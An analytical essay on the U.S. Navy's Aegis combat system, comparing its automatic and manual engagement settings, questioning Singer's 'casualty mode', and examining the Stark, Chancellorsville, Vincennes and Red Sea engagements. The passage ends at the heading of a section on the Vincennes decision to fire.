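Scharre was impressed that the crew kept a hand on the key even in Auto-Special. "They weren't trusting the automation at all!" he wrote, and he concluded that this distrust was the point. His account is good evidence that the controls exist, that a trained crew can use them quickly, and that the Navy teaches its crews to be wary of automatic fire, but it is much weaker evidence about a ship under attack.

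The sailors dealt with one track at a time and knew that each was a target. They did not have to decide whether it was an airliner or a jet with a broken transponder, so the times mostly measure how fast a crew can shoot after deciding to fire. Galluch told Scharre that Manual works well against one or two threats. The demonstration therefore compared the settings in conditions where, by his account, a crew hardly needs the automatic ones.

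After each shot at Dahlgren, the tactical action officer turned the key back to red, which was the habit that reassured Scharre most. It would be difficult to keep up in a large raid, the kind of attack Auto-Special exists for. If missiles matched an Auto-Special statement every few seconds, turning the key back would block the ship's next shot each time. The officer would presumably have to leave the key at green, and the ship would then lose the human step that came before launch at Dahlgren.

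The crew was also a showcase crew in some respects, since it worked under the commander of the school that trains Aegis operators, with functioning equipment and a guest watching. The Navy did not let Scharre record the sailors' commands, so readers cannot check how many confirmations each shot involved or whether the crew shortened the usual procedure.

Live tests could fill some of these gaps, but no published test report seems to name Auto-Special. Automatic engagement at sea dates back to at least May 1974, when an Aegis development model on a trials ship automatically detected, tracked and engaged two drone aircraft, hitting one directly. Recent public accounts give the targets and results but not the engagement settings. In October 2023, for example, the destroyer Carl M. Levin intercepted two short-range ballistic missile targets while engaging two drones that stood in for subsonic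 cruise missiles. The U.S. Navy called the test, Vigilant Wyvern, a realistic raid, but its announcement does not make clear who or what decided to fire.

The Navy wants to know a ship's "probability of raid annihilation", roughly the chance that it destroys every missile in an attack. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in *Aegis Modernization* (fiscal year 2014) that testers could not assess this for the new version of Aegis. They had no adequate simulation of the combat system and no Aegis-equipped self-defense test ship on which to try the whole sequence from detection to kill. In its fiscal 2019 report, DOT&E still described range safety as a limit on self-defense testing, since testers cannot fly realistic attacks all the way into a crewed ship.

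The 2019 report found that performance against single subsonic and supersonic diving missiles matched past results, but single shots are a poor guide to raids. If a ship has an independent 95% chance of destroying each missile, its chance of destroying all eight in a raid is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, because the ship must divide its illuminators and its sailors' attention among the missiles. DOT&E also reported raid tests off California in the summer of 2018, in which the cruiser Mobile Bay faced groups of subsonic stand-ins for missiles. Again, the published summary does not link the results to an engagement setting.

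The crew of the cruiser Chancellorsville should have fired at a target drone during an exercise on November 16, 2013, but did not. Controllers at Point Mugu in California flew the 13-foot drone straight at the ship. They then ordered it to turn away, but it did not respond, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*. The drone hit the ship, started a fire and gave two sailors minor burns.

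The Navy's report put most of the blame on equipment, but it also faulted people on the ship and ashore. According to The Malibu Times' *Cause of Drone Crash Determined*, the crew did not raise a "rogue drone" alert or follow recommendations to fire. Almost everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely and was concentrating on collecting data.

The public accounts do not include the cruiser's setting. Since it did not fire, presumably either no Auto-Special statement matched the drone or the key was not at green. That was sensible for an exercise in which drones were supposed to fly at the ship and turn away, because the ship might otherwise have automatically shot down every one of them. It also meant that the ship depended on someone recognizing within seconds that this drone was different, and a person in the loop can fail by doing nothing, just as a person on the loop can.

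Crews in the Red Sea have since faced real attacks on that timescale. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the captain of the destroyer Carney told reporters that his crew had only seconds to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles, and that he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, watch teams and systems. The Navy probably learned more from those months of fighting about when crews will trust automatic fire than it could have from any simulator, but it does not appear to have published which settings its ships used.

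## What "casualty mode" means

Nine years before Scharre's book came out, the military technology writer Peter W. Singer, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, published a different list of Aegis modes. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) lists four: Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. In Casualty mode, by his account, the computer protects the ship in whatever way "it calculates is best".

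If that is right, Aegis has a mode with much looser limits than Auto-Special. Under Auto-Special, the computer fires only at tracks that meet the crew's written conditions. In casualty mode, a computer that does whatever it calculates is best would presumably choose some of those conditions itself. Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Regulating the Next Generation of War Machines*, distinguish two aspects of autonomy. A machine has more "independence" the less often it needs an operator, and more "discretion" the more freely it can change its plan without guidance. In their terms, Auto-Special has a lot of independence but very little discretion, while casualty mode as Singer described it would have a lot of both.

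### Singer's list beside Scharre's

| Singer's mode (2009) | Singer's description | Nearest setting in Scharre (2018) | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | People work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot | Semi-Auto | Well |
| Automatic Special | People set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out | Auto-Special | Nearly the same name, but a different description |
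| Automatic | Operators receive data, but the system works without them | Auto SM by name, Auto-Special by behavior | Poorly, since Auto SM waits for a person to act |
| Casualty | The computer does what it calculates is best to protect the ship | None | No match |
| None | None | Manual | No match |

Two of Singer's names for the modes closely match Scharre's, so Singer, or someone he relied on, had probably come across real Aegis terms. "Automatic Special" is an odd phrase that someone is unlikely to have made up, and Scharre reported nearly the same one after watching a crew at Dahlgren.

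The descriptions agree less well. Scharre's settings differ mainly in whether a person must approve each shot. Telling a computer to destroy bombers before fighters determines the order of the shots, but not whether each one needs approval.

Singer and Scharre also order the modes differently. Singer called Semi-Automatic the mode with the least autonomy, and his list seems to go up from there, with Automatic Special second. Scharre ranks Auto-Special as the most automated of the four modes and puts Manual below Semi-Auto. Anyone who mixes the two lists could badly misjudge how much of the decision Auto-Special leaves to people.

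Singer also described a mode as applying to the whole system. He wrote, for example, that the cruiser Vincennes was in Semi-Automatic when it shot down an airliner in 1988. Scharre described settings that apply to individual doctrine statements. The difference may reflect a change in the system between the 1980s and 2018, or Singer may have simplified.

### Where the list came from and where it went

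Singer gave no source for the list in either the Brookings commentary or *Robots at War*, which made the same argument in the Wilson Quarterly that month. *Robots at War* describes casualty mode more vividly, saying that the system operates "as if all the humans are dead". The phrase suggests that he understood "casualty" in its everyday sense of a dead or wounded person.

Both articles draw on his book *Wired for War*, so its notes are the obvious place to look for the origin of the list. A Defence IQ review criticized the book for putting its references in a 40-page appendix without marking in the main text which statements have one.

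Many people who write about autonomous weapons read the book. According to the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), which hosted Singer for a lecture in 2011, it was a bestseller and official reading at the National Defense University. Marra and McNeil, writing in a Harvard law journal, cited it when describing autonomy as a robot's relative independence. This is good evidence that lawyers and officers used the book, but not that they adopted its account of Aegis. Later work that repeats the four modes adds no support for that account unless the writer has a source other than Singer.

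### What the Navy calls a casualty

In the Navy, a casualty can be a piece of equipment, a usage decades older than Aegis. The U.S. Navy Bureau of Ships' *War Damage Report No. 51* (1945), about destroyers damaged in the Second World War, has a section on "Machinery Damage and Casualty Control". Casualty control means containing breakdowns and keeping the ship running.

Official writing about Aegis still uses the word this way. In September 2017 the Navy planned to test a new version of the system on the destroyer John Finn. DOT&E reported that the test was unsuccessful because of a target failure and a "test ship system casualty". The trouble with IFF equipment aboard the Gettysburg in 2024 would be a casualty in the same sense.

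The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires a chapter on how the ship assigns each threat to a weapon. Its four main topics are manual assignment, semiautomatic assignment, automatic assignment, and assignment "under casualty conditions". Somebody who saw headings like these in a real manual could easily have mistaken the fourth for a mode like the first three. That is only a guess about how Singer's list arose, but it would explain why the list ends with an equipment term, straight after "Automatic".

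The same chapter also makes it fairly clear that "casualty" refers to damage to the combat system. For electronic warfare, the manual must first describe an undamaged system in manual mode and then explain how various changes affect it. The list of changes includes "automatic or semiautomatic mode", "combat system casualties", and "reduced manning level" as separate items. If a casualty were a mode, it would belong with the first item, and if it meant dead or wounded sailors, it would overlap with the third.

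Elsewhere, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires descriptions of "reduced capability configurations", meaning the combat system with selected equipment out of action. None of these passages mentions Aegis, so they show how the Navy uses "casualty" in combat system manuals generally.

### What happens when Aegis equipment fails

The best public example from an Aegis ship concerns its gun and appears in *MK 34 Gun Fire Control System*, an older Navy course sheet that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. Normally, Command and Decision assigns the target, a computer works out where to aim, and an operator in the combat information center presses the firing key.

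If the operator's console or its computer fails, the gun goes into what the FAS course sheet calls a "casualty configuration". Sailors then control it from a touch-screen panel in the gun mount's loader room. They receive the target's data over a voice circuit and enter it by hand. If the gun's optical sight still works, it can supply the bearing, and the sailors enter the rest, such as the range.

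Reading out and entering a target's position by hand is slow. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 10 seconds. In that time, a boat at 30 knots moves about 150 m, which the sailors can probably correct for, but a missile at 300 m/s moves 3 km. Working by hand might keep the gun useful against boats and targets on shore, but it would be nearly hopeless against a sea-skimming missile.

For the gun, then, a casualty shifts work from the computer to people, the reverse of what Singer described. But the course sheet does not cover the ship's missiles, which are the main subject of the argument about Aegis and autonomy.

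Much less public information is available about the missile side. According to *Fire Control Systems*, Aegis constantly runs built-in tests and automatically switches to backup equipment when they detect a failure. In that sense, Aegis responds to casualties automatically, but the response changes which equipment is used. Nothing in the manual's description suggests that it also changes who approves a shot.

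No public document seems to explain what Aegis does if Command and Decision is lost. Command and Decision holds both the doctrine statements and the track database, so losing it should make automatic engagement harder, unless a backup computer takes over. Crews may be able to pass targets to the weapons control system by hand, as they can with the gun, but that is speculation. More detail is unlikely to come out soon, because DOT&E's March 2025 report on a recent version of Aegis is classified, and its next full report, expected after testing ends in fiscal year 2027, will be too.

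A ship without its Aegis computers may still have an automatic defense at close range. Many warships carry Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, calls it "essentially a stand-alone weapons system" that can work automatically or manually against missiles and aircraft that get past the ship's other defenses. In a U.S. Navy article about testing the gun, an Aegis program director at Dahlgren also called it "independent", although he was praising work to connect it more closely with Aegis. This gun is largely responsible for the job that Singer gave to casualty mode, stopping whatever is about to hit the ship.

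### Which reading fits best

Singer thought "casualty mode" was a last-ditch autonomous mode. It could also be a fallback for damaged equipment, or a setting that the Navy has since renamed or dropped.

A last-ditch mode would have a plausible purpose. One missile could kill everyone in the combat information center but leave hundreds of sailors alive elsewhere in the ship, and they would want the ship to keep defending itself. The radar, computers and launchers would have to survive the hit, and somebody would have to have left the Fire Inhibit Switch key at green. In that case, an active Auto-Special statement would already make the ship fire at any track that met its conditions. A separate mode would add something only if it also fired at tracks that no statement covered, which would override the limits that protect airliners and friendly jets while nobody was watching.

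Published support for this reading is weak apart from Singer. *Nintendo War*, a chapter of *Moths to the Flame*, describes a captain who could give the system "complete control of all weapons and sensors" in an all-out attack. It names no mode or source, and it wrongly calls the frigate Stark a cruiser. Its captain is also alive and making the decision, which sounds more like Auto-Special. *Fire Control Systems* credits Aegis with "a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare", but Auto-Special would also explain that.

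Scharre doesn't mention casualty mode, which is some evidence against the last-ditch reading. He was writing a book about autonomous weapons, and a mode that ran without the crew would have been the most important thing he could have learned at Dahlgren. The Navy might have kept it from him, though, since it restricted what he could record. The omission is much weaker evidence against the fallback reading, because he watched a crew with working equipment and had no particular reason to ask how the system handles failures.

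A renamed or abandoned setting is harder to rule out. The Navy has updated Aegis many times, and different ships have had different versions at the same time. Singer's "Automatic" is also missing from Scharre's list, so the names may well have changed between the two accounts. But no public document seems to record such a change, and an old setting called "casualty" could have been a fallback for damaged equipment.

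The evidence favors reading "casualty" as equipment failure. The evidence for the word's meaning is strong because official documents from 1945 to 2017 use it for broken machinery, and the specification distinguishes it from both operating modes and crew shortages. There is weaker evidence on whether Aegis crews could ever select something called "casualty", and what the missiles would then have done. A single Navy manual listing the modes of an early Aegis ship could settle that. Until then, writers should attribute casualty mode to Singer, give the date, and avoid presenting it as a known fourth level of autonomy.

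Equipment failure could still produce something close to what Singer described. Suppose the crew's displays fail while an Auto-Special statement is active and the key is at green, but the radar, Command and Decision and the launchers keep working. The ship would presumably keep firing at tracks that met the statement, and the crew supervising it couldn't see what it was shooting at. They could turn the key to red, but that would disable every weapon on the ship in the middle of an attack.

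## How captains choose a setting for the threat they face

An Aegis captain can leave every doctrine statement switched off, even after all of them have been written and tested. Galluch told Scharre that commanding officers are "constantly balancing" readiness to fire against the chance of firing by accident. An active statement gives the fastest response to a missile, but any passing airliner or friendly jet could match it by mistake.

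### Who may activate the statements

Only the captain can activate weapons doctrine, unless written orders delegate that authority to the tactical action officer on watch. Scharre saw this as an important difference from the Army's Patriot system. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of the Ramage, while the officer who decided to fire in the first mistaken Patriot shootdown of 2003 was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

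The written order matters most when the captain is asleep or on the bridge, because a sea-skimming missile may reach the ship before anyone can find the captain. A captain who keeps the authority to turn on automatic fire knows that nobody else will do so, but could lose the first minute of an attack. Delegating the authority saves that minute but relies on the judgment of a less experienced officer.

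### Months at sea with nothing active

Galluch said he was comfortable "driving around for months at a time with no active doctrine" in the Persian Gulf, as long as the statements were tested and ready. In his account, a ship activates weapons doctrine only when it expects a fight, so manual is the normal setting. A crew can activate tested statements in seconds, so a ship that gets some warning loses little by waiting.

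Activating automatic statements only during alerts reduces the risk that they will wrongly match a friendly or civilian aircraft. Suppose, using an invented rate, that a package of these statements, with the Fire Inhibit Switch at green, would make such an error once in 1,000 hours. A crew that left the package active throughout a six-month deployment, about 4,380 hours, could expect 4.4 wrong matches, compared with 0.01 for a crew that activated it only for ten one-hour alerts. The real rate is secret and presumably much lower, but at any steady rate the first crew would run 438 times the risk. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because friendly jets are more likely to be in the air during an alert than on a quiet night.

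Readiness to fire also depends on the ship's weapon posture. According to the Navy slide on the Federation of American Scientists site, Weapon Posture 1 is for exercise firings or "when directed by operational commanders", so the captain's superiors have a say in how ready the ship is. The slide also lists postures 2 and 3, in which the ship is presumably less ready to fire. The slide cites a tactical note that appears to date from 1994, so current practice may differ.

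### Packages for small and large attacks

Crews typically group their statements into two kinds of package. Non-saturation doctrine is for when the crew has time to evaluate each threat carefully. Saturation doctrine, which uses Auto-Special, is for attacks with more threats than the operators can handle one by one. Galluch described such an attack as "kill or be killed", and he grouped his saturation statements so that one button would activate them all.

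A raid that a crew could handle manually might be too much for the same crew an hour later if it is busy with other tasks. Galluch put the watch at ten or twelve people, who might be controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small patrol boats when cruise missiles arrive from several directions. "You can miss things coming in," he said.

The single button saves time, but it changes how the ship treats every kind of track the package covers. A captain who expects only sea-skimming missiles could instead activate the statement for those and leave the others off.

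### How many engagements fit in the time available

A simple queue shows why the size of the attack matters so much. If each engagement occupies the team for s seconds and T seconds are available, then:

number of engagements = T / s, rounded down

The values of s below are assumptions that fit the rough times Scharre observed at Dahlgren. In the horizon calculation, the slower sea-skimming missile takes 84 seconds to reach the ship and the faster one takes 30. The last two columns use the shorter times the ship has to launch if it must hit the attacker at least 5 km away.

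| Setting | Assumed s | T = 84 s | T = 30 s | T = 62 s | T = 19 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 s | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Semi-Auto | 18 s | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Auto-Special | 5 s | 16 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

A captain can also use the formula to find which settings are fast enough to engage n missiles in T seconds, since each engagement can take no more than T / n seconds. With 84 seconds to engage four of the slower missiles, the crew has 21 seconds for each, which is just enough for Semi-Auto. With 30 seconds to engage four of the faster ones, it has 7.5 seconds for each, and only Auto-Special is quick enough.

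The model treats the watch as one team that finishes each engagement before starting the next. Real crews may be able to work on several at once, which would raise the numbers for Manual and Semi-Auto. The model also assumes that all the missiles appear together and that every shot hits. Missiles that arrive in waves would give the crew more time, while misses would mean engaging some targets again.

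Under Auto-Special, the number of illuminators could limit how many targets a ship can engage. Suppose each target needs an illuminator for 20 seconds. A destroyer's three illuminators could then handle 12 targets in 84 seconds and three in 30 seconds, fewer than the 16 and six in the table. Missiles with their own radar seekers would ease this limit.

The model's largest omission is probably identification, which the Dahlgren times also leave out. If identifying a track added 15 seconds to every Semi-Auto engagement, the crew could complete two engagements in 84 seconds instead of four, and none in 30 seconds. The model also counts a shot at a friendly jet as a completed engagement.

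### Warning time, air traffic and orders

Weather can change the best setting from one day to the next. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, quotes engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory who list "missile doctrine selection" among the things the environment affects. If bad conditions cut the radar's detection range to a third, the slower missile would arrive 28 seconds after detection instead of 84. On the queue's assumptions, a Manual crew would go from two engagements to none, while Auto-Special would still allow five. Conditions that extend radar detection past the horizon would give the crew more time and might let the captain stay in Manual.

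The choice also depends on the missiles a captain expects. Automatic fire suits fast sea-skimmers because they leave little time to respond and few aircraft fly that low. Missiles that dive from high altitude may give more warning, but engaging them automatically requires broader altitude limits, which put aircraft at risk.

Heavy air traffic gives captains reasons to choose either manual or automatic engagement. More airliners and friendly jets mean more aircraft that a statement could wrongly match, which is a reason to have a person approve each shot. But they also give the ten or twelve people on watch more tracks to identify and less time for each. Mixed settings are one compromise. Having people control every shot doesn't fully prevent mistakes, since a captain's order led the Gettysburg to fire on its own side's jets.

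Rules of engagement can rule out some settings for some targets. The US Navy's investigation into the 1987 attack on the frigate Stark, released in redacted form (2018), quotes the rules then in force in the Persian Gulf. Ships had to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, repeat the request until they got a satisfactory answer or a warning became appropriate, and then take graduated action. A computer that fires within seconds of a match would skip those steps. But captains also had to avoid waiting too long, since the rules stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

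### The Stark, 1987

The Stark did not have Aegis, but it had a Phalanx gun. On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship. The Stark did not fire any weapons, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

Its captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters three days later that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He said the rules then in effect counted Iraqi aircraft as friendly. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that those rules made manual the correct choice. Galluch gave much the same reasoning for leaving Aegis doctrine off.

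Brindel also said that Phalanx was being switched to automatic when the first missile hit. The US Navy investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had even switched it to its manual anti-air mode. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says that the crew put it in standby at about 21:08, a minute before the first hit. The two accounts disagree about what happened before then, but neither supports Brindel. Sharp's is the better evidence because his team reconstructed the attack from radio recordings and testimony from the people on watch.

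The times in Sharp's reconstruction are approximate:

- **21:03.** The fighter is 43 nautical miles away. A sailor asks to send it a radio warning, and the tactical action officer replies, "No, wait."
- **21:05.** The fighter turns toward the ship at a range of about 32.5 nautical miles. Nobody in the combat information center notices.
- **21:07.** The fighter launches its first missile. The tactical action officer notices the turn and has an ensign call the captain, who is in neither place the ensign tries. The ensign then goes to the weapons control console and has to ask the executive officer to get out of the seat.
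- **21:08.** The fighter launches its second missile. The Stark sends its first radio warning.
- **21:09.** The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later.

The Phalanx operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the tactical action officer. He was still away when the missiles hit.

The Stark's crew had time for manual engagement, so a slow setting does not explain this outcome. The first hit came about four minutes after the fighter turned and about two minutes after the first launch. At 40 seconds each, a crew could complete six manual engagements in four minutes and three in two. The Stark's crew could not use that time because people were away from their consoles and did not believe an attack was coming. The tactical action officer assumed the fighter would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and the watch was preparing to write a report on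 it.

A captain's choice of setting is of little use if the watch thinks the captain chose a different one. Captain Brindel believed he had set a readiness condition called III Yellow, but the tactical action officer and two others on watch thought it was III White.

Setting Phalanx to automatic might have saved the ship, but the gun had been intermittently failing one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for calibration since March 22. The ship also never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

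### The Chancellorsville, 2013

The cruiser Chancellorsville was testing a new version of its Aegis software when a target drone hit it in November 2013. The drone wrecked the ship's main computer room and did more than $30 million in damage, according to Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015).

The crew, who did not act on the combat system's recommendation to fire, had some reason to doubt what they saw. According to the investigation, as quoted in Navy Matters' *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a post on a pseudonymous blog, drone tracks would "coast" and seem to be inbound even after the drone had turned away. A radar system coasts a track when it loses the target and keeps drawing its predicted path. The blog's own analysis is polemical, but the quotation would explain much of the crew's inaction, since sailors who had seen this happen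 several times would probably expect the next drone to have turned away too.

The blog gives the drone's top speed as 515 knots, or about 265 m/s, so an operator who waited ten seconds to see whether the track corrected itself would let a drone at full speed come 2.65 km closer. The controllers ashore knew that their control system had failed or misbehaved several times that day, but they did not tell the crew. According to the blog, which again quotes the investigation, the "rogue drone" call from the range came 17 seconds after the impact.

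Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that "false confidence in the system" made people slower to recognize the problem and respond to it, according to NBC San Diego. He took administrative action against the captain, the tactical action officer and two other crew members. He faulted the captain in particular for failing to use all the tools available to protect the ship.

The captain could have left automatic fire off and set a range inside which the crew would shoot at any drone still approaching. This would have kept a person in the loop and left them less to decide in the last few seconds.

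The Stark and the Chancellorsville are also a biased sample, because the Navy investigates ships that get hit and writes no report on a ship that spends six quiet months in Manual. Readers can learn from the two cases how a crew can fail to fire in time, but not how often that happens.

### What crews have said about the Red Sea

The destroyer Carney had little notice of its first fight in the Red Sea. In the U.S. Navy's account, things "abruptly changed" around four in the afternoon on October 19, 2023. A radar technician in his sleeping quarters heard an order to clear the decks, which he had never heard before. The ship destroyed four land-attack cruise missiles and several drones, according to Burgess's *USS Carney's Success Showed Value of Aegis, SM-2, VLS, Alert Crew*. The missiles were apparently heading for Israel, so the crew may have had more time to evaluate them than if the ship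 had been the target.

The Carney made 51 engagements in six months, according to Naval News' *USS Carney Commander Comments on Destroyer Repairs and “Battle Luck”*. That averages one every three and a half days. Some days, such as October 19, had many more, but the average suggests that the crew spent far more time waiting for attacks than fighting them. A captain in that position has to be able to start automatic fire almost at once without leaving it on for months.

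Anti-ship ballistic missiles left the least time to respond. In Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, the ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said that an engagement took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. Under the queue's assumptions, a Manual engagement would take too long, a Semi-Auto engagement would fit only near the top of that range, and Auto-Special would allow one to four engagements.

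This suggests that the Carney's crew relied on a good deal of automation against ballistic missiles, but not that they used Auto-Special. A practiced crew may work much faster than the assumed times, especially if it has decided beforehand how to respond to such a missile. Robertson's range may also cover only part of the process that Scharre timed. Ballistic missiles are probably among the safer targets for automatic fire, since their speed and steep path are unlike an airliner's.

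In January 2024, the destroyer Gravely's Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile of the ship (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At 300 m/s, a missile covers that distance in about six seconds. Whether or not a person approved the burst, the crew must have had the gun ready well before the missile got that close. The Stark's crew could not have fired in time, because its Phalanx was in standby and the operator was away.

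### Help from shore and from software

Captains now get advice on their settings during a deployment as well as before it. According to Janes, Robertson credited a network of technicians ashore with helping the Carney's crew use and adapt Aegis against Houthi missiles and drones. The network included tactics instructors from the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics and training for surface ships.

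The same center had learned from earlier attacks in the Red Sea, in 2016. Most of the Navy's data on how the environment affects its combat systems had come from simulations and from exercises off Virginia and Southern California, where conditions are easier. Filipoff quotes the center as saying that it updated its Aegis and SPY radar doctrines after the attacks to account for effects it had not previously seen in a live engagement. It also sent teams with recommended configurations to every deployed and soon-to-deploy ship. Even a careful doctrine review board can therefore start from poor estimates of how much warning the ship will get.

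Engineers at Johns Hopkins had built a prototype system, SEAWASP, to improve those estimates. It modeled how local conditions would affect the radar and showed the crew when to launch a rocketsonde, a small rocket that measures the air as it descends. By 2001 crews had tried the system on several deployments and liked it, and the Navy asked Johns Hopkins to plan its installation on existing ships. About two years after the 2016 attacks, Filipoff found that rocketsondes and sensor-equipped helicopters were almost absent from the operational fleet, although sailors on the cruiser Mobile Bay launched a rocketsonde in October 2017.

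A captain can use an aid like SEAWASP to learn whether to expect 84 seconds of warning or 28. To choose a setting, the captain also needs to know how often the ship's doctrine statements would match nearby aircraft, which depends on the traffic and on how reliably the crew can identify it.

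## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch after his watch team told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship. But the ship's computer had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code.

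The main public source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the seven-minute flight from interviews and the ship's data tapes, which recorded every track and many of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two senior watch officers did at their consoles, so nobody can check which tracks they were examining.

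### The surface fight

American warships were protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After the attack on the Stark in 1987, new rules of engagement allowed captains to fire without waiting to be shot at. Intelligence reports had warned that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and might attack over the July 4 weekend.

At about 9:45 a.m. Iranian time, the Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from Revolutionary Guard gunboats. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13. The fight lasted 20 minutes, during which Flight 655 took off and was shot down. At 10:20 a round jammed in the cruiser's forward gun. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center.

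The Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters, which the 1988 release omits but a fuller copy of the *Formal Investigation* includes. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history from the Navy's history office, says the Iranian fire near the helicopter was probably a warning. Some officers thought Rogers's aggressiveness had caused his trouble. If they were right, he was partly responsible for how little time he had, because he had taken the ship into a gunfight near an airfield that airliners used.

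### How the airliner became an F-14

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late, for a short trip to Dubai. The Aegis radar detected it over the runway, 47 nautical miles from the ship. A longer-range radar could not have given the crew more warning, because the aircraft had only just taken off.

A standing order in the fuller copy required ships to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner that label when it crossed the coast. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the label "unidentified assumed hostile" in his endorsement of the investigation.

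The F-14 identification came from a misread IFF reply. The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code, Mode III 6760, throughout the flight, but the sailor supervising identification saw a military one, Mode II 1100. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code.

Fogarty's team worked out how this probably happened. The sailor selected the airliner's track as the plane left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF readout accepted replies only from a set distance, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the track, so it stayed near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew toward the ship. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals farther than normal, and a military aircraft on the ground at the airport could have answered the query.

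The sailor announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain. Command and Decision never held a Mode II reply for that track.

Several checks could have caught the mistake. The sailor looked for the flight on a list of airline flights, but it had left late and did not match the listed time. According to Cox, the dark room and a difference in time zones also made the check harder. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

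The crew also sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Some went out on a military distress frequency, although the Navy briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer there. On the civilian distress frequency, the crew addressed an "unknown aircraft" by its course and speed. Fogarty considered such warnings ambiguous and thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic controllers to monitor that frequency. The lack of an answer was therefore weak evidence of hostility, like a missing IFF reply.

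### The false reports of descent

Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. His superior agreed but told him to warn it first. When the aircraft reached that distance, Rogers held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Crew members then began to report that it was descending. The tapes contradict three recollections, the first and last of which came from the same sailor:

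| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a sailor recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Fogarty's explanation relied heavily on stress. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that sailors who already believed they faced an attacking F-14 unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought that the sailor reporting the track might have called out only its range, which others mistook for altitude. That is plausible because the plane was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have sounded like a descent.

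Some of the crew may have been remembering what they saw after the ship fired. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Rogers later gave a different explanation, which Dotterway examined in detail in a 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner's track 4474. The nearby frigate Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, but it did not alert the operators. Another ship then happened to assign 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending far away.

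Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By his account, an operator typed in the number and reported the A-6's descent.

The tapes support part of this. At 10:22 someone at a fire control console selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet, moving at 448 knots, while the airliner was much closer and flying at about 360 knots. The sailor who recalled 12,000 feet at that time may have heard or seen the A-6's altitude. If the crew next read the airliner's true altitude of about 10,000 feet, the aircraft would have seemed to descend.

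But nobody recorded the voice circuit, so there is no proof that the operator passed on those figures. Five seconds of data on the wrong aircraft also do not easily explain why sailors kept reporting a descent for the next two minutes. Dotterway plotted 18 recollections and found that the recalled altitudes tended to fall over time. This confirms that the crew remembered a descent, but not that they were watching another jet. Cox accepts the track-number explanation. The mix-up probably contributed to the mistake, and stress and expectation probably sustained it.

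### The decision to fire

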